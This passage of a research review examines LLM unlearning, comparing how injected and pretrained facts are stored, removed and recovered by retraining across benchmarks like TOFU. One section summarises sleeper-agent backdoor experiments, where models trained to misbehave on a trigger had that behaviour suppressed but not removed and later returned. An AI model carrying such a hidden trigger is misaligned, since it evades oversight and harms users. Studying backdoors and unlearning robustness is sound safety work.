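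To study the cause, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was followed by "Mark" a chosen number of times. They then unlearned the lists and retrained the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". After the longest retraining, the model produced the pair in every test when the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, in 23% of tests when it had occurred three times, and in none when it had occurred once. Injected facts therefore vary in how easily they can be recovered. Recovery is much more likely when the retraining text is strongly associated with the missing fact, and the birthday test is designed to exclude such associations.

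TOFU is less suitable for tests that need independent facts. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that even TOFU's retrained reference model often answers correctly about authors it never saw, probably because the invented authors resemble one another. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) notes more generally that when the forget and retain sets overlap in this way, training on one can teach the model about the other. The comparison with a model that was never taught the book titles controls for this problem, but many relearning tests on TOFU have no such control.

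*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearned models with a reference model that had never learned the facts. It trained both on the TOFU forget set, which contains all the answers, and measured how fast their scores rose. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training on refusals regained the facts rapidly. The paper's own method slowed this down, but not to the reference model's rate. Since the reference model was learning the facts for the first time, the comparison suggests that the standard methods had left some trace of the facts in the models.

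*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) also provides evidence that doesn't depend on retraining. It injected facts, removed them, and asked about them in wording that neither stage had used. Between 77% and 87% of the models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or a KL-based method still showed knowledge of the facts. Even models that matched a retrained reference model on the original wording generally showed remaining knowledge under the new wording. Deeb and Roger's birthday result holds when the format changes from sentences to multiple-choice questions, so it is stronger than a test on the original wording alone, but it can't be typical of all injected facts.

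### Replications on both kinds of fact

In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) repeated the retraining test on both kinds of fact with two models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Zephyr-7B-beta. The table gives percentage accuracy on the birthdays and historical dates after unlearning and then after retraining. KUnBR is their own method.

| | Llama 3: birthdays | Llama 3: dates | Zephyr: birthdays | Zephyr: dates |
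|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.3 | 63.2 | 96.1 | 56.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 23.5 → 87.2 | 25.9 → 50.6 | Not reported | 25.3 → 56.3 |
| Gradient difference | 64.9 → 80.2 | 25.9 → 68.3 | 32.5 → 46.5 | 26.0 → 58.9 |
| Training on wrong answers | 61.7 → 73.8 | 18.3 → 65.8 | 35.7 → 47.5 | 24.1 → 58.9 |
| RMU | 36.3 → 88.5 | 24.2 → 68.3 | 46.5 → 54.1 | 20.9 → 59.5 |
| NPO | 71.3 → 78.3 | 26.5 → 67.7 | 47.1 → 55.4 | 24.1 → 56.3 |
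| KUnBR | 36.9 → 43.9 | 25.9 → 36.0 | 26.8 → 47.1 | 25.3 → 28.5 |

On Llama, accuracy on the birthdays was 74–89% after unlearning with the five standard methods and then retraining, far above Deeb and Roger's results for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. But for those two methods and NPO, accuracy was above 60% even before retraining. These methods had not removed most of the birthdays, so the runs are weak evidence on whether removed birthdays can be recovered. Guo and colleagues list one learning rate for each method, apparently for all the sets and both models, and it may have been too low to remove the birthdays from Llama.

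Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the birthdays to 23.5%, about the level of guessing, and retraining brought it back to 87.2%. This comes close to a failed replication of Deeb and Roger's main finding on injected facts, because gradient ascent is gradient difference without the training on a retain set. Guo and colleagues don't say whether they used the corrected birthday set. If they used the version with duplicate names, the high recovery would match what Deeb and Roger found before the correction.

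The Zephyr results fit the corrected finding better. With the standard methods, accuracy on the historical dates returned to its original level or slightly above it, while accuracy on the birthdays reached only 46–55%, compared with 96.1% before unlearning. If 25 points are subtracted from each birthday score for guessing, Zephyr ended with between 30% and 43% of its original knowledge of the birthdays. Injected and pretrained facts therefore differed clearly, but the injected facts were far from completely removed.

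Deeb and Roger found high recovery of pretrained facts with the methods they tested in 2024, but newer methods have done better. KUnBR first runs gradient difference on the whole model and finds the groups of layers where the forget set produces the largest gradients. It then puts those layers back into the original model and repeats unlearning on them with the other layers frozen, so that changes elsewhere can't mask what they still contain. On Llama, retraining brought the historical dates back to 36.0% after KUnBR, compared with 68.3% after ordinary gradient difference.

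*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also uses the retraining test on Years and WMDP-Deduped, to evaluate methods designed to withstand retraining. In a similar test, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts on five topics and retrained the model on two of them. The model then answered at most 9 of 60 questions on the other three.

KUnBR also produced an exception to the usual contrast on Zephyr, where retraining recovered more of the injected facts than of the real ones. Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 47.1% on the invented birthdays, but only from 25.3% to 28.5% on the historical dates.

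## Where injected facts are stored and how long they last

Two methods removed the random birthdays almost completely. Deeb and Roger suspect this is because fine-tuning changes a model only superficially. Researchers often call such changes shallow. The word can mean at least four things, and each would make unlearning easier for a different reason.

- Small change. Fine-tuning alters few weights, or moves them along few directions, as LoRA does by design. A small edit could then reverse it.
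- Confined change. The fact sits in a few layers or components, so an unlearning method could work on those and leave the rest of the model alone.
- Few routes. The model recalls the fact only when a prompt resembles the training text. Suppressing the answer to such prompts would then be nearly the same as removing the fact.
- Quick loss. Later training on something else wipes the fact out, so almost any further fine-tuning would remove it, including a crude unlearning run.

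A fact can be shallow in one of these senses but not in another. For example, it might depend on only a few weights but last a long time because later training rarely changes them.

Fine-tuning a model on an invented fact has to add something to the weights, because a model that has never seen Carmen Montenegro's name has no knowledge of her to draw on. The idea that fine-tuning is shallow therefore can't fully account for invented facts. That idea comes partly from research on abilities, and it holds that fine-tuning mostly makes a model use some of its existing abilities more and others less, a change that further training can easily reverse.

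### How many weights a fact needs

In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) wrote five absurd facts that contradict common knowledge. One was that mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on the space toilet that killed the dinosaurs. They fine-tuned PaLM-8B, a Google model with 8 billion parameters, on Alpaca, a general set of instructions with responses, and occasionally replaced a training example with a statement of one of the facts. They measured recall by checking whether the model could predict unusual keywords such as "Uranus", "79" and "toilet" from the words before them.

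They then separated the weight changes caused by the absurd fact from those caused by the Alpaca examples. The model retained the fact when they cancelled the smallest 90% of the changes due to it, but no longer predicted any of the keywords when they cancelled the largest 20%. The memory therefore depended on a minority of the weights, though a tenth of this model is about 800 million weights.

The changes due to the fact were also almost at a right angle to those due to Alpaca, with a cosine similarity of 0.003 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A value near 0 is unsurprising, because two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. But the changes from two separate blocks of ten presentations of the same fact had a similarity of 0.88, so the method can detect agreement.

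Sun and colleagues used these findings to erase the facts. Every 500 training steps, they kept only the largest 15% of the accumulated weight changes and reset the rest, and they trimmed the total change again at the end. Recall of the absurd fact fell to nearly zero, while performance on Alpaca barely fell. The procedure worked equally well whether the fact had appeared once every 800 steps or once every 25. This is probably because a fact that makes up a small part of the training data causes smaller weight changes than the main task does, so trimming discards those changes.

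This supports the idea that an injected fact can be a small change, but trimming has limited use for unlearning. The developer has to trim during training, before anyone asks for a removal, and trimming would presumably also discard rare facts that are true and useful. Sun and colleagues did not run the same test on pretrained facts. A pretrained fact such as King's pseudonym may also depend on a minority of the weights. If so, the size of the change would not explain why injected facts are easier to remove.

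### Which layers hold new facts

Typical language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier findings on recall. Attention combines the parts of a person's name into one representation, the feed-forward layers use it to look up facts about that person, and a later attention layer selects the detail needed to answer the question. On this account, pretrained facts are stored mainly in the feed-forward layers.

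Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested where a model stores new facts. They asked the model Qwen2.5-1.5B questions about real things from Wikipedia, such as the capital of a state, wording each question in several ways. They kept the facts it always got right, which they treated as known, and those it never got right, which they treated as new. They fine-tuned the model on 8,000 of each and tested it on known facts that were not in the training data. In some runs they trained only one type of layer.

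| Layers trained | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on known facts in training | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.010 | 0.946 | 0.931 |
| Feed-forward only | 0.941 | 0.997 | 0.782 |
| All | 0.946 | 0.990 | 0.780 |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Training only the feed-forward layers taught the model nearly as many new facts as training the whole model, while training only the attention layers taught it the question format but almost none of the facts. The injected facts are therefore loosely confined to the feed-forward layers. Pretrained facts appear to be stored there too, so an unlearning method cannot easily use location to separate the two.

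The last column suggests that the two kinds of fact share more than a type of layer. Accuracy on the other known facts peaked at 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. It stayed high when the training data contained no new facts, so the drop came from learning them rather than from fine-tuning itself. Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger Qwen model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

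They traced the damage to similarity between names. In a further experiment, they taught the model invented facts about things with either realistic names or random identifiers. After learning that the made-up city Bergadena is in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect, and even a million new facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting. With realistic names, forgetting grew sharply with the number of new facts.

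This complicates the claim by Chew and colleagues that injected facts are relatively isolated. A fact about a random identifier may well be isolated, but Carmen Montenegro and TOFU's other invented authors have realistic names, so what a model learns about them probably overlaps with what it knows about real people. Kaplan and colleagues measured damage from adding facts, not from removing them, but overlap would probably cause damage either way, which would fit the losses on real authors in TOFU.

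Making only a small change to the weights doesn't guarantee that other facts are unaffected either. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with LoRA at several ranks and with other methods that limit how the weights can change, but accuracy on the other known facts still ended between 0.78 and 0.84. They got much better results by limiting changes to the model's predictions. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and then penalised the model for drifting from the copy's predictions while it learned the new facts. Accuracy on the other known facts ended at 0.91, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty.

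Benchmarks that inject facts by ordinary fine-tuning may therefore start unlearning from a model that has already lost some of its pretrained knowledge. Comparing scores just before and just after unlearning would miss that loss. The loss also complicates the argument that returning to the pretrained weights does no harm to other knowledge. If injecting the facts damaged that knowledge, returning to the pretrained weights would restore it, and the model could score higher on it than it did before unlearning.

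Even a fact confined to a small part of a model can be hard to remove. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained eight tiny models from scratch, each on text containing a different secret, such as a number, a date or a street name. They traced each secret to some of its model's 32 attention heads and edited only those heads. The edit failed for the four secrets traced to five heads or fewer and succeeded for the four traced to nine or more, although in a separate run, editing a single head succeeded. The pattern probably arose because more heads gave the edit more weights to change, but training length also varied. The models learned their secrets in their only round of training, so these were not injected facts in the usual sense.

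### Routes to recall

Facts learned from a single fixed sentence are the most likely to be recallable in only a few ways. To avoid this, Zucchet and colleagues train their models on several different biographies of each invented person. They then test the models with sentences they have not seen used for that person. The models pass, so a model can recall an invented fact without its original wording when the training text varies.

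Sun and colleagues also varied the wording, with 200 versions of each absurd fact. Their test is narrower, because it checks for the same keywords in the same kind of sentence. But they found that the keywords spread to other prompts. After learning about the mammals from Uranus, PaLM-8B used "79" in answers about how fast mammals run, how far they have travelled and even their DNA, though none of these answers follows from the absurd fact.

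This effect doesn't fit neatly with either a shallow or a deep view. The fact affected answers to prompts well outside its training text, so it wasn't tied to one question. But the model carried over just the number, and a model that had properly absorbed the fact would use 79 only for the date of arrival. The effect was much weaker with two other versions of each paragraph, one that used the same keywords in sensible statements and one with the words in random order. Asking only about the fact itself may therefore not be enough to test unlearning, since the model could stop giving the false date and still say that mammals run at 79.

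### A probe for memorised text

Rupa and Andy looked for a difference between the two kinds of knowledge inside Pythia-70M, a small open model with 70 million parameters. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Pythia-70M can recite some texts that are common on the web, including software licences and the filler text "Lorem ipsum". For each of these, Rupa and Andy wrote a paraphrase in the same style that the model could not recite.

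They trained the probe to separate memorised texts from paraphrases on all pairs but one, then tested it on the remaining pair. Because the test text was new to the probe, high accuracy depended on features that memorised texts share, not on particular words. With eight texts, accuracy rose from 0.563 at the model's input (chance is 0.5) to 0.992 after the last layer. With 30 texts that they had looked up in Pythia's training data, it reached 0.965 at the best layer.

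Rupa and Andy then fine-tuned Pythia-70M on one invented string until the model could recite it almost perfectly. A probe trained on naturally memorised texts scored 0.500 on this string at six of the seven depths they checked and 0.521 at the other. In a second test, they injected five strings at once and looked for a feature that the five shared. Accuracy reached only 0.514, below the 0.683 from a check of how well the probe could tell apart texts that the model had not memorised. The injected strings therefore lacked the internal mark of naturally memorised text, and the probe found no other mark that they shared.

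This result doesn't prove that injected knowledge is shallow, because the probe doesn't directly test any of the four meanings of the word. Rupa and Andy showed this by editing the activations at one layer to remove the direction that the probe reads. The probe's advantage at that layer collapsed, but the model still recited the licences, and the log-probability of the memorised texts fell by at most 0.116 per token. The model doesn't seem to need the signal that the probe reads in order to recite. An injected string without that signal could still be easy to recall and hard to remove.

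The test is also very small. It covers one string and then five, in a model far smaller than those in most unlearning studies, and it tests recall of exact wording, whereas TOFU and RWKU test knowledge of facts. Half of the eight natural texts are software licences, which must have appeared many times in the training data, while the model learned the injected strings in a short burst of fine-tuning. The two groups therefore differ in number of repetitions, type of text and stage of training. Part of the probe's success also doesn't depend on memorisation, since a version of Pythia-70M with random weights, which can't have memorised anything, produced about three fifths of the average effect, although not in the last layer. Rupa and Andy call their reading narrow and take the result as a reason to be careful when applying findings on injected text to pretrained content.

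The same paper used the probe to check whether traces of memorised text remain after unlearning. Gradient ascent, NPO and training on refusals all lowered the probability of the naturally memorised texts, though the first two did so by damaging the model to varying degrees. The probe scored 0.929 at the last layer both before unlearning and after each method. Rupa and Andy conclude that the methods changed the model's output but not the memory's internal form. The evidence is thin because the sample is small. When they shuffled the labels at random, the probe's best score across several layers still reached 0.929 in about one case in twenty, so even the score before unlearning is not far above noise. The probe also could not detect the injected string before unlearning, so it can't show whether unlearning removes injected text more thoroughly than naturally memorised text.

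Developers of tools for inspecting a model's internals often test them on models fine-tuned to misbehave in a known way. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues investigate whether adding the behaviour after pretraining, through sample conversations or synthetic documents, makes it unrealistically easy to find. They study behaviours, but the same question applies to benchmarks of injected facts.

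### How long fabricated facts last

If injected facts disappeared quickly under any further training, successfully unlearning them would mean little. Sun and colleagues tested whether they last by continuing to train PaLM-8B on Alpaca after the last appearance of each absurd fact. Forgetting was substantial at first, then levelled off. After 200 presentations of a fact, the model still retained much of it 10,000 steps later, and even after 10 presentations it retained some of the keywords. When a fact appeared just once every 1,200 steps, the model came to predict all of its keywords.

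The result held for PaLM models with 128 million to 24 billion parameters, for Google's Gemma-2B, and for two other fine-tuning datasets. The 200 presentations all used different wordings, so exact repetition wasn't necessary. But most of the runs used only two examples per step, so 10,000 steps amount to 20,000 examples, a short run compared with pretraining.

PaLM-8B forgot the sensible paragraphs much faster than the absurd ones, even though both contained the same keywords. It also forgot the scrambled paragraphs faster than the absurd ones. Sun and colleagues say memories last longest when a statement is moderately novel, between statements that fit what the model already knows and statements with no structure.

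TOFU's biographies were written to be plausible, so they seem closer to the sensible paragraphs than to absurd claims like the toilet from Uranus. If the pattern carries over, invented authors would fade sooner than absurd claims, and a benchmark made of absurd claims might be harder for unlearning methods. Five facts are a small basis for that prediction, though, and the sensible paragraphs are also odd. One combines an orchestra, mosaics and insurance brokers to fit in all the keywords, so it doesn't read much like a biography.

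These results separate two of the four meanings, because they show that a small change can be durable. The absurd facts depended on a minority of the weights but still survived thousands of steps of training on other material. This may be partly because their weight changes were nearly perpendicular to those from Alpaca, and training in an unrelated direction has little effect on the weights that hold the fact.

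### When pretrained facts disappear quickly

Sun and colleagues did not measure how fast pretrained facts fade in the same runs, but Kaplan and colleagues made a similar measurement when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples. The model's accuracy on facts from pretraining fell from 0.820 to 0.795. Pretrained facts thus held up well under this kind of training, as the absurd facts did in PaLM-8B, but the models and measures differ too much to compare the two rates.

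A model can also lose pretrained facts quickly. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model of 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. The same generator produced both sets of biographies, so the two groups differed only in when the model learned about them. Within a few hundred steps, the model's performance on the original people collapsed, before it had learned much about the new ones. Performance fell further when there were more new people.

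Zucchet and colleagues give two reasons why the model loses knowledge about the original people early in fine-tuning. First, the initial round of training left the model overconfident, so it gave definite wrong answers about people who were not in its training data, and fine-tuning had to correct this before it could teach the model much. Second, fine-tuning meanwhile overwrote older associations in the feed-forward layers. The attention patterns remained stable, and a very simple network with no attention layers showed the same behaviour, which supports the idea that the damage is in the feed-forward layers. Mixing biographies of the original people into the new data limited how much knowledge was finally lost but did not prevent the early drop. The model showed no such loss when the fine-tuning data contained only some of the original people and nobody new.

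A model trained only on biographies is an extreme case, and Qwen's loss of 15 points is probably a better guide to ordinary models. Even so, pretrained facts can clearly be lost quickly too. The content of the later training seems to matter a great deal. Training on general instructions did little harm to absurd facts in PaLM-8B or to pretrained facts in Qwen, while training on new facts about similarly named people or places did considerable harm to older facts.

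This is one possible explanation for the birthday result. Training on wrong answers, one of the two methods that removed the birthdays, teaches the model different years for the same names. These new facts closely resemble the old ones, so they may have overwritten them much as new biographies overwrote old ones. Overwriting can't explain everything, however, because the same method failed on the pretrained historical dates.

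### Removal by unrelated training

Roger has since suggested that fine-tuning on something unrelated could probably remove the birthdays as well. The evidence comes mostly from experiments on behaviours rather than facts. Researchers build sleeper agents by fine-tuning a model to behave badly whenever a trigger appears in the prompt, then test whether further training removes the behaviour. One method is to train the model to talk like a pirate, which is unrelated to the trigger.

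*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to talk like a pirate stopped the bad behaviour in some versions where training on helpful and harmless replies had failed. The bad behaviour came back when the experimenters then tried to make the model stop talking like a pirate, so the pirate training had apparently suppressed it without removing it. Pirate training mostly worked on one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another version had learned the behaviour from less training data and without examples of written-out reasoning, and neither kind of training worked on it, even at learning rates too high for practical use.

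Behaviours acquired by fine-tuning are therefore sometimes fragile, depending on details of the training that no one has fully explained. A model can stop following a rule of behaviour because it has adopted a new manner of speaking, whereas it either can or cannot supply a person's year of birth when asked. The absurd facts in PaLM-8B, which are more like birthdays than like a trigger, survived unrelated training well.

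The return of the bad behaviour matters for unlearning too, since most unlearning methods are also fine-tuning. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, note that harmless fine-tuning can partly undo what a model acquired earlier in training, and that abilities removed by unlearning can re-emerge. If recent changes are the easiest to reverse, further training would tend to undo the unlearning of a pretrained fact and bring the fact back, because the fact is older than the unlearning. An injected fact is also recent, so there is no particular reason to expect it to return. That would fit the high recovery of historical dates and the low recovery of birthdays in the retraining test, even if the model stores both in the same way.

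## Experiments that vary one property of the target

Facts about Carmen Montenegro and facts about Stephen King differ in more than how recently the model learned them. How often the facts appeared in training, how varied their wording was, how they link to other facts, and whether they are invented may also affect how easily a method removes them. Some experiments test these properties by changing one and keeping most of the others fixed.

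Invention is the least likely direct cause of differences in unlearning. A training text doesn't show whether the person in it exists, so if the name is new to the model, training on a given biography changes the weights in the same way whether its subject is made up or is a real dentist with no presence on the web. Invention can therefore matter only through other properties. It guarantees that the model has had no earlier exposure to the facts, and it usually means that nothing else in the training data mentions them.

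### Number of exposures

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, varied the number of exposures directly. They trained four small GPT-2-style models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. For one sixth of the people, the data contained ten times as many biographies as for the others. The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people, which taught them to answer questions in general, so the experimenters could test them on people they knew only from biographies. By the end of training, the models scored about 80% on these questions, with little difference between people with more biographies and people with fewer, so both groups started unlearning from a similar level.

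The unlearning methods used only questions and answers. Krishnan and colleagues then tested the models both by asking the questions and by giving them the start of a biography to complete. When they used gradient ascent to remove people's employers from the smallest model, its score on the questions fell below 20% for both groups. But its score for completing biographies stayed about 20 percentage points higher for the frequent people, a difference that did not show up on the questions.

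The same pattern held at all four model sizes and with SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the current model with the target model. The exception was training on refusals, which taught the models to answer "I don't know", but they still completed at least 98% of the biographies correctly in both groups.

One weakness of the experiment is that it varies exposure and wording together. The extra biographies used newly drawn sentence templates, so people who appeared more often were also described in more wordings. The experiment does hold fixed whether the facts are invented and the training stage at which the model learns them.

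It also shows that invented facts aren't always easy to remove. The models learned these facts in pretraining, their only round of training. Gradient ascent suppressed the models' answers to questions while leaving more of the biographies intact in larger models. But studies of facts added by fine-tuning have also found that the facts can still come out when questions are reworded, so the problem can't be attributed to pretraining.

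Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on real facts with OLMo-7B, whose pretraining corpus is public. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a book's title and its author, appear within 200 tokens of each other in that corpus. They then made the model unlearn either frequent or infrequent facts from each of three datasets, which covered capitals, books and general Wikipedia facts, and used facts of medium frequency as the retain set. The median count for the frequent group was about 170 to 820 times that of the infrequent group, depending on the dataset.

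Frequent facts were harder to remove than infrequent ones in all three datasets. For the same loss of other abilities, the model's score on reworded questions fell less for frequent facts. Comparing runs with equal losses is fairer than comparing them at a single learning rate. Sometimes the score on reworded questions fell, but the model kept more than 99% of its starting score for judging whether a given answer was true.

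The counts are a rough measure of exposure because they depend on exact strings. *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice* appears near Shakespeare's name only 128 times in the corpus, which puts it in the infrequent group with *Dead to the World* by Charlaine Harris. The model has surely read about *Othello* far more often under its short title. Frequent facts also have more links to other knowledge, so the OLMo test doesn't isolate exposure as well as the test with invented biographies. The two tests have different weaknesses, but both show an effect in the same direction. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in image classifiers in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, where strongly memorised images were typically harder to unlearn.

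### Rare and popular facts

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), the group behind DUET, tested popularity again in *The Silence of the Facts*. They built UNLamb, a benchmark of 11,600 questions on real facts from Wikidata. They ranked the facts by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects and made forget sets from the two ends of the ranking. They first fine-tuned each model on all the questions, then applied four unlearning methods. The table gives ROUGE-L recall for forget sets containing 10% of the facts (1,160 each).

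| | Rare: forget set | Rare: retain set | Popular: forget set | Popular: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1 8B** | | | | |
| Before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| Gradient difference | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
| RMU | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |
| **Gemma 7B** | | | | |
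| Before unlearning | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| RMU | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove than rare ones, and that removing them is more likely to damage other knowledge. Their results on Llama support only part of this. Gradient ascent and NPO lowered the score on popular facts much further than on rare ones, while gradient difference and RMU lowered it further on rare facts.

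Whether removing popular facts does more damage to other knowledge is also less clear than it looks, because the methods that damaged the retain set more had usually removed more of the targets. With NPO, the model lost about 0.27 points on the retain set for every point it lost on popular facts, and 0.26 for rare facts. With gradient ascent, the loss was about twice as large for popular facts, at 0.72 points compared with 0.36 for rare facts.

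For forget sets of 15%, Borisiuk and colleagues recommend a different method for each kind of fact. Gradient difference lowered the score on rare facts to 0.454 and left the retain set at 0.728. Gradient ascent at a lower learning rate lowered the score on popular facts to 0.499 and left the retain set at 0.842. With these settings, removing popular facts did less damage to the retain set at a similar level of forgetting.

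The learning rate has a large effect here too. When gradient ascent targeted the rare 15%, doubling the rate from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowered the forget score from 0.941 to 0.021 and the retain score from 0.985 to 0.038.

The Gemma results support the conclusion better, since scores on popular facts barely changed under three of the four methods. But Gemma had never learned the rare facts well. Even after fine-tuning, it scored only 0.46 on them before unlearning, compared with 0.91 on popular facts.

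A similar difference in prior knowledge affects the Llama results. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 0.536 on the most popular 15% of facts and 0.051 on the rarest 15%. The rare facts, though true, were therefore close to injected knowledge, whereas Llama had learned many of the popular facts in pretraining and was then trained on them again. UNLamb therefore varies popularity and training stage together, although all its facts are real. Its results on Llama resemble those from the fine-tuned Llama in DUET, where popular facts were also easier to suppress.

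### How much popularity could explain

Differences in how often facts appeared in training could still explain part of the gap between celebrities and invented authors. Even the infrequently mentioned books that Krishnan and colleagues removed from OLMo-7B appear near their authors' names more than 100 times in its corpus, whereas a model is trained on each TOFU answer only five times. If facts that appear more often are harder to remove, facts about King will be harder to remove than facts about Montenegro even if the stage of training makes no difference.

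The size of that part is hard to estimate because the number of readings in fine-tuning can't be compared directly with the number in pretraining. TOFU's five readings come in a short run at the end of training, and five readings scattered among trillions of tokens would leave a much weaker memory. A fairer comparison would use real people who appear in only a few documents, such as the private individuals Maini and colleagues had in mind, but they are hard to use as pretrained targets because a model may have learned nothing about them.

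### Several wordings of the same fact

If injected facts are easy to remove because the model can recall them in only a few ways, teaching each fact in several wordings should make it harder to remove. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on the same invented facts written in different forms. They used TOFU+, which adds paraphrases to TOFU, and Eval-DU+, which has 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 invented people, such as that Richard Perry is the father of Reid Perry.

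In the simplest version, the fine-tuning data contains one wording of each fact. In the others, it contains three wordings of each fact to forget, each fact to keep, or both. The unlearning texts and the test questions use wordings that are not in that data, so a method can't do well just by suppressing the fine-tuning sentences.

Wu and colleagues score the trade-off between forgetting and retention. They stop unlearning at many points and measure the average probability of correct answers, separately for the facts to forget and the facts to keep. They divide each average by its starting value, plot the ratio for the facts to keep against the ratio for the facts to forget, and take the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means both kinds of fact disappear at the same rate, and an area of 1 would mean the targets disappear before any of the facts to keep are lost. The figures below are for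 gradient ascent with one unlearning text for each fact.

| Area under the trade-off curve | Llama-2-7B, Eval-DU+ | Gemma-2-2B, Eval-DU+ | Qwen3-4B, Eval-DU+ | Llama-2-7B, TOFU+ | Qwen3-4B, TOFU+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording of every fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Three wordings of facts to forget | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Three wordings of facts to keep | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
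| Three wordings of every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Selective removal was harder when only the targets had extra wordings, as the shallow-storage account predicts. Wu and colleagues also used three unlearning texts for each fact and a second method, which subtracts a task vector. The area fell in 19 of the 20 comparisons across these variations, though by only 0.01 for Llama on TOFU+.

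When every fact had three wordings, however, removal became slightly easier or stayed the same in all 20 comparisons. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrases lead the model to structure its knowledge better, which lets an unlearning method target a fact more precisely. A simpler possibility is that the outcome depends on how well the model has learned the targets compared with the facts it should keep. Extra training on the targets alone would then make removal harder, while extra training on all the facts would make little difference.

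The experiment can't separate the effect of more wordings from the effect of more repetition. The model made the same number of passes over the data whether each fact had one wording or three, so it saw a fact with three wordings three times as often. Showing a single wording three times as often would have provided a control.

The measure also makes models trained on more wordings look somewhat better, because it divides by the starting score, which is higher for those models. On Eval-DU+, Llama gave the correct completion of a new sentence an average probability of 0.68 after training on three wordings and 0.47 after training on one. Wu and colleagues therefore also report how much the model retained, without rescaling, once the probability for the targets had fallen to 0.1. With gradient ascent and one unlearning text, Llama retained 0.16 when every fact had one wording, 0.15 when every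 fact had three, and 0.12 when only the targets had three. The result for paraphrasing only the targets is therefore less dependent on the choice of measure than the result for paraphrasing everything.

Rewriting TOFU with more varied wording for all 200 authors probably wouldn't make it hard in the way that pretrained targets are hard. Varying the wording only for authors in the forget set would probably come closer. It would also better match the case of King, whose facts appear on the web in more wordings than most of the related facts that a model should keep.

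### Facts in the same passage

In most pretraining text, a fact appears in the same paragraph as other facts. A page about *The Shining*, for example, may contain facts about Stephen King to unlearn and facts about the film's actors to keep.

Wu and colleagues reproduced the problem with invented facts by fine-tuning on passages that each combined everything about one person, with three versions of each passage. They then tried to remove facts scattered across many people, so that most passages contained both facts to forget and facts to keep. In a second test, they removed everything about a few people. In a third, they kept the passages but gave each fact its own sentence. The table again shows gradient ascent with one unlearning text, and its first row repeats the result for separate facts with three wordings.

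| Area under the trade-off curve | Llama-2-7B, Eval-DU+ | Gemma-2-2B, Eval-DU+ | Qwen3-4B, Eval-DU+ | Llama-2-7B, TOFU+ | Qwen3-4B, TOFU+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facts | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Passages, scattered facts removed | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Passages, whole people removed | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Passages with one sentence per fact, scattered facts removed | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 | – | – |

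When the facts were mixed together in passages, gradient ascent removed target facts and other facts at about the same rate in most cases. This effect was larger than that of extra wordings, and it occurred with wholly invented facts that the model learned in fine-tuning. Removing whole people was easier than removing scattered facts, though the two tests removed different facts. TOFU combines two favourable conditions, since it teaches facts separately and removes whole authors.

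Giving each fact its own sentence recovered most of the loss on Llama and less on the other two models. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from sentences that state several facts at once. Wu and colleagues suggest that entangled wording makes the model learn, and then lose, the facts together. The passages also resemble the short unlearning texts less than separate facts do, which may have contributed. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the facts to keep, but this didn't remove the problem. With this method on Llama, the area for scattered facts was between 0.52 and 0.56 on Eval-DU+ and about 0.47 on TOFU+.

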